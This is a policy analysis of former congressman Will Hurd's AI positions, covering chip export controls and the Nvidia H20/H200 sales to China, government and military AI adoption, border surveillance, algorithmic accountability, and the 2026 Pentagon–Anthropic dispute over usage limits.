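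In his 2023 plan, Hurd wanted to keep sensitive AI technology from "falling into the wrong hands", but he did not say which technology or whose hands. If he meant chips and chipmaking equipment, the plan follows from the 2020 paper. If he also meant AI models, his argument about code applies to them, since a model's parameters are a file that people can copy. The Biden administration tried to control some of these files with its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

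A closed model is an intermediate case because its developer can keep the file on guarded servers. Export controls would be almost useless for open-weight models after publication.

### Selective cooperation with China

The same paper recommended cooperating with China "selectively and pragmatically" on a few matters, because of the risk of accidents. A military AI system might act in a way nobody intended, or one side might misread what the other's system was doing, and the two countries could end up in a conflict neither wanted. The Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET proposed talks on AI safety with Chinese and Russian experts from inside and outside government, where each side could explain its military doctrine. They wanted these talks, and the crisis communications that Hurd's resolution later called for, in place before an accident happened.

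A government can refuse to sell a country lithography machines and still agree with it on whom to call when a drone goes astray, because neither side has to give up an advantage to prevent an accidental war. But in practice, a government that wants good relations with Beijing may hesitate to enforce its export controls, and this may have happened in 2026.

### From a ban to licensed sales

In October 2022 the Biden administration went well beyond the 2020 recommendations by restricting exports to China of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips, for civilian as well as military use. It tightened the controls in October 2023, a few weeks after Hurd published his campaign plan. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits.

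The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in the spring of 2025 and allowed them again that July. David Sacks, then at the White House, called the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip". A group of former officials replied in a letter that it was "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities", as Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) reported. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected that the H20 was far better than anything Chinese firms were mass-producing (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025)). Sacks was comparing the H20 with Nvidia's best chips, but Moolenaar's comparison with Chinese chips is more useful for judging how much the sales would help China.

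The administration then agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. CSIS's *Export Controls* dates the decision to December 2025 and describes a fear that making H200s for China would use up capacity that Nvidia needed for American customers. The January 2026 rules were meant to prevent this. China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers bought, and Nvidia had to certify that there were enough in the United States. Chinese buyers had to show that they had security procedures and could not use the chips for military purposes, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

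Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)). The January rules allow civilian sales and forbid military ones, so they are closer to the 2020 paper's recommendation on chips than Biden's ban is. Pottinger's objection therefore applies to that recommendation too. Once a chip is in a Chinese data centre, American officials will struggle to find out who is using it and for what. This makes the careful targeting that Hurd supported harder to enforce than a ban on all sales.

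His recorded view predates the H20 and H200 decisions. AI chips were also much weaker in 2020, so his support for the paper doesn't show that he would accept sales of the H200.

China itself held up the sales. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, said in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wanted to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had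 sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them, but did not say why or for how long.

### Whether chip controls work

Defenders of the controls claim only that they slow China down. In August 2025, CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* described them as a "strategic speed bump" and noted that DeepSeek's founder had called the chip controls his company's biggest constraint. But according to Moolenaar's committee, DeepSeek built its R1 model with the help of H20s, so the controls made its work harder but did not stop it from building a strong model.

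Moolenaar's comparison is more relevant to Hurd's version, which relied on equipment controls. In mid-2025, after years of heavy spending, Chinese firms were still not mass-producing chips as good as one Nvidia had deliberately weakened. That result matches the goal of the 2020 paper, but it doesn't prove that equipment controls were the cause, since advanced chips are hard to make even with the right machines.

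The best evidence against the controls is that Chinese companies can get around them. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Chinese companies can also rent computing power without moving any chips. Megaspeed provided it from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Hurd argued in 2016 that controls suit goods that officials can track, and said they couldn't track code. Officials can track a chip in Malaysia, but the computing power it supplies is more like code because it reaches the customer over the internet.

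The 2020 recommendations didn't cover rented computing power and focused on allies that made chips or chipmaking equipment. Singapore and Malaysia mattered because companies could house the chips there.

BIS closed part of this gap in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Exporters also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres abroad to get around the limits on shipping chips.

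Enforcement has been at least as weak as the rules. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but in November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the department had been late to restrict the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the commerce secretary put good relations ahead of the strict enforcement that the 2020 paper called for. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". Their complaint supports better enforcement and does not show that controls can't work.

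Other critics say the controls hurt the United States. The Center for Data Innovation argued in 2025 that Nvidia's expected $15 billion of Chinese sales in the second half of that year would pay for American research, and that Chinese spending on Nvidia's chips kept money from Huawei, Nvidia's rival. It feared that restrictions would drive Chinese firms to develop and adopt domestic alternatives. This criticism applies less to Hurd's version of the controls than to the bans of 2022 and 2023, since his would have allowed most chip sales to continue.

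The events of 2026 also weaken the argument. Washington offered China a better chip than the H20, and Beijing limited imports anyway to encourage its own industry. China had been under American controls for four years by then, and they may have contributed to that policy. But lifting the controls did not bring the customers back, and a country determined to make its own chips will need chipmaking equipment whether or not it can buy Nvidia's chips.

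Congress was considering tighter controls on chips and equipment in early December. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists an AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over chip exports, and a Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their advanced chips. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee supported adding such measures to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says the AI Overwatch Act would also ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

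The proposal closest to Hurd's is the Match Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. In 2020 he supported seeking matching restrictions through close coordination with the two governments.

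## His case for AI in government, defence and intelligence

Export controls can at most slow China down. Hurd also wanted the US government to move faster by using more AI itself. When he introduced his resolution on a national AI strategy in September 2020, he said "to keep up we must embrace AI in the government", as well as in business and education, according to Ripon Advance.

He never explained exactly how the government's own use of AI would help the country compete. The link is clearest in cybersecurity, where agencies will need AI if their attackers use it to work faster. Nextgov's *U.S. Must Keep Artificial Intelligence Edge to Keep Security Threats in Check* reports that he told journalists in September 2018 that China's military intelligence units were already looking for ways to break into other countries' systems with AI. He said "we're in a real race with the Chinese" in this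 field.

A faster passport office has no comparable effect. The best argument for including it comes from Alvin Wang Graylin, even though he denies that there is a race. If he is right that countries gain mainly by using AI widely, the federal government is a good place to start because it is the country's largest employer.

### Faster paperwork

On 7 March 2018 Hurd chaired the second of his subcommittee's three AI hearings, on the use of AI in federal agencies. According to the hearing transcript, *Game Changers* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2018), he wanted every dealing with the government to "take less time, cost less money, and be more secure". His staff spent their days helping people who were stuck waiting for veterans' benefits or Social Security. He hoped better service would also restore some trust in government.

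Hurd admitted that he had expected to find little AI in use, but the witnesses gave several examples. The National Science Foundation was testing software that suggested reviewers for research proposals. The Department of Homeland Security had developed a machine-learning system that could block more than 120,000 unwanted phone calls a month, and the same technology could protect emergency lines from callers trying to jam them.

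Keith Nakasone of the General Services Administration (GSA) described the agency's experiments with robotic process automation, software that does routine clerical work. One was a pilot for checking vendors' offers, which Hurd and Kelly used as an example in their white paper that autumn. But Nakasone called such automation a foundation for later AI, so the pilot is better evidence for automating paperwork than for AI.

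John Everett of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, warned against treating AI as "magic". He said agencies should first identify their problems and count what a system would cost over its whole life. Hurd then asked how a manager at, say, the Census Bureau could find out which tools might help. The National Science Foundation's witness offered to put such a manager in touch with his own staff, which suggests that agencies had no regular way of learning from one another.

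Hurd made the case to a wider audience that June in Fortune. In *Washington Needs to Adopt AI Soon or We'll Lose Millions*, Hurd and Cianciolo (2018) pointed to banks, where automation had cut the work of replacing a lost card from at least a week to seconds, and asked why the government couldn't do the same for passports. The comparison is too generous to automation, since the new card still has to be posted and a passport office has to check who the applicant is.

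Their main figures came from the consultancy Deloitte, which estimated that automation could save at least 96.7 million of the 4.3 billion hours that federal employees work each year. That is about 2 per cent, worth $3.3 billion. Two years later Michael Cloud, a Republican congressman from Texas, told the House that the saving could reach 1.2 billion hours and $41 billion, also citing Deloitte. The high figure is 12 times the low one, so neither is much use for planning a budget. Saved hours also save money only if agencies employ fewer people or give staff more useful work.

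Hurd and Cianciolo also cited a larger sum, the roughly $60 billion that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, overpaid in 2016. They argued that AI could find such errors sooner, so that investigators could pursue the costliest ones. They did not estimate how much the government would recover.

### Two laws on government technology

Hurd wrote the Modernizing Government Technology Act, which became law in 2017, to help replace the government's old computer systems. Before then, an agency that saved money by scrapping an old system usually lost the money, so it had little reason to replace one. Hurd and Cianciolo explain that the Act lets agencies keep those savings. It also created the Technology Modernization Fund, where agencies can apply for upgrade money that they later repay. The House agreed to put $150 million into the fund for 2019, and Hurd planned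 to press the Senate for more, according to ExecutiveGov. The Act doesn't require anyone to use AI, but an agency will struggle to use it if its records are in systems that can't exchange data.

Hurd had much less to do with the AI in Government Act, though his hearings had drawn attention to the subject. Four senators introduced the first version in September 2018, the day after he and Kelly published their white paper. One of them, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, linked government use of AI to competition more directly than Hurd had. MeriTalk reported him saying that America would not have an edge in AI "if our own government isn't making the most of these technologies". LegiScan's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) lists only Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, and Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, as sponsors of the 2019 House version. Hurd did not speak in the debate before the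 House passed it on 14 September 2020.

The *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), as printed in the Congressional Record, did address the gap that his Census Bureau question had exposed. It set up a five-year centre at the GSA to advise agencies on AI and publish what they were trying. The White House budget office would tell agencies how to remove obstacles to AI while protecting civil liberties and avoiding discrimination. Each agency then had to publish a plan for following this guidance, or state that it neither used AI nor expected to. The House bill went no further in the Senate, but Congress included the measure in a large spending act that became law in December 2020.

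### Speed and safety in defence

The 2020 paper from the Bipartisan Policy Center and Georgetown University's CSET, which Hurd and Kelly helped to shape, strongly favoured certain kinds of military AI. It praised Project Maven, which used machine learning to help analysts search drone video for hostile activity during the campaign against Islamic State. It called this arrangement human-machine teaming, in which software sifts the evidence or suggests a course of action and a person remains responsible for the result.

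Teaming works only if people trust the machine to the right degree. The Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET noted that researchers disagreed about whether people trust machines too little or too much, and wanted the Pentagon to study the question and train operators accordingly. They also wanted detailed guidelines for the five ethical principles the Pentagon had adopted that February, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They added that military lawyers should work out how courts martial would assign blame when an autonomous system went wrong.

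The two organisations worried mainly that machine learning was not reliable enough for dangerous work. Such systems could fail without warning in unfamiliar situations, and even experts struggled to see why. Everett had told Hurd's subcommittee that changes too small for a person to notice can make a program label a panda as a monkey with high confidence. In a war, an enemy would make such changes on purpose. The organisations feared that failures in critical systems could lead to friendly fire or start an unintended fight.

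The Pentagon also had trouble testing machine-learning systems. It usually tested a system exhaustively before using it, but these systems can produce far too many different outputs for that, so officials were improvising tests. The Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET wanted NIST to lead the search for better methods, including tests that continue after a system enters service. They advised defence and intelligence agencies to limit machine learning to work where a failure would not endanger anyone, such as office administration, until systems met much higher standards.

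Hurd adopted this advice in the resolution he submitted in September 2020, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing the sense of Congress* (2020). It urged security agencies to prioritise AI for "non-critical tasks" until systems were reliable and secure enough for more.

His 2023 campaign plan has no such condition. It calls on the government to "quickly deploy and integrate state-of-the-art AI tools" in defence and intelligence to stay ahead of new threats. The 2020 paper had warned about this motive, saying competition could push countries into using "untested and poorly understood systems". Each side fears the other will be first, so each is tempted to cut its testing short. If a faulty system then mistakes a patrol for an attack and fires, the other side has only minutes to decide whether it was an accident. Hurd's advice that America should act as if it were behind makes this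 worse by keeping the country under constant pressure to hurry.

The two positions are compatible if the Pentagon moves fast on payroll and spare parts and slowly on weapons, which may be what Hurd meant. It would still have to decide how fast to move on intelligence analysis, which falls in between. A program that searches drone video doesn't fire at anyone, but an officer may order a strike because of what it finds.

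Advocates of speed can reply that the paper's assessment is old, because AI has improved enormously since 2020. That is a good reason to reconsider which tasks are safe to hand over, but testing remains a problem and is if anything harder with language models, because they can produce almost any text. Advocates can also argue that a rival may use AI to gain an advantage while America is still running tests. But Hurd's own resolution said that military AI would succeed only if its operators trusted it. Soldiers who have seen a system fail may switch it off, so some of the time saved on testing would be lost later.

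Hurd's 2023 plan would require permits for "powerful AI models" in general. In his 2024 essay, he proposed that developers apply for a permit before releasing a model to the public, so a model built only for the Pentagon might never need one.

### Watching the border

In 2023, Hurd also wanted to equip the Border Patrol with AI so that it could watch "every mile of our border", using the smartest technology, including kinds "that don't yet exist". At his 2018 hearing, Douglas Maughan of the Department of Homeland Security told him that Customs and Border Protection was already adding AI to a system, shared with other countries, for assessing international travellers. The agency was also paying startups to work on prediction and on matching records to people.

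Cameras that cover every mile will record ranchers and their visitors as well as smugglers. Hurd's plan doesn't say what the government would record, how long it would keep the recordings, or whether the police could use them for other purposes. His white paper with Kelly had quoted a witness, Ben Buchanan, on this last danger. Buchanan called it "secondary use", in which somebody collects data for one reason and somebody else later uses it for another.

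Hurd could reply that a sensor in the desert only needs to detect a person crossing, not identify them. A system with that limit would be fairly harmless, but he didn't propose it. He had said in 2020 that China's government cared nothing for privacy or civil liberties. If that is the difference between the two countries, an American surveillance programme needs rules that protect privacy and civil liberties.

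### Decisions about people

His most specific safeguard dates from 2018, when he and Kelly recommended that federal, state and local agencies make sure their algorithms are "accountable and inspectable" when they use AI for consequential decisions about people. They were responding partly to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, which had written to them that April that government decisions made with AI raised basic questions of fairness and due process. Someone who loses a benefit has a right to know why and to challenge the decision, which is difficult if the agency can't explain it.

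The white paper's example was software that some American judges used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. A judge who saw only the score could not have noticed this disparity. Hurd wanted some federal research money spent on reducing this kind of bias.

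It is less clear what "inspectable" requires, because Hurd and Kelly didn't choose between a strict standard and a weaker one. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist whose testimony the paper quotes, thought that the training data should be available and that every algorithm should be able to explain its output. But Everett had told Hurd that machine-learning systems could not explain their conclusions, and DARPA was only beginning a programme to change this. By Isbell's standard, agencies would have had to keep most machine learning out of benefits and sentencing. A weaker standard, under which outsiders can examine the data and check the results for bias, would have allowed much more machine learning and still let them find the problem ProPublica found.

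The safeguard also doesn't clearly cover surveillance, because watching someone is not yet a decision about them. To limit surveillance, Hurd relied more on privacy law and Congress. EPIC's *Reps. Hurd, Kelly Introduce Resolution to Guide U.S. AI Policy* (2020) notes that his resolution called for federal privacy legislation and regular oversight of the executive branch's AI. In 2019 he had described asking questions about "how new technology is being adopted" as Congress's most important role, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. Congressional Rep. plans national strategy to maintain global artificial intelligence lead*. Oversight can expose a bad system, but usually only after it is in use, and there is more to oversee when agencies adopt AI faster.

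### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its AI. The armed forces were already using Anthropic's Claude models widely, mostly through the data company Palantir. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the government had acted illegally, but a second designation, made under a different law, stayed in force. An appeals court had refused in April to lift that one, saying that doing so would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a conflict. In September the Pentagon said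 it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

The military adopted Claude quickly, argued about the limits afterwards, and then had to remove a tool its staff relied on. Agreeing on the limits first would have delayed adoption but might have avoided this. A supplier's conditions also give little protection, since OpenAI soon made its own deal with the Pentagon without the constraints Anthropic had sought.

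Hurd's recorded views predate the dispute and could support either side. He wrote in 2024 that the governance of powerful AI should not depend on the whims of a few people, which is a reason not to let a company's executives decide what the military may do. But he had also warned that authoritarian states would set no limits on autonomous weapons, which is a reason for America to set limits of its own. The Pentagon's five principles don't settle the matter, since a general and a supplier can disagree about whether a weapon is "responsible" and "governable". Congress could settle it by banning specific uses by law, and the limits would then apply whichever company's model the Pentagon bought.
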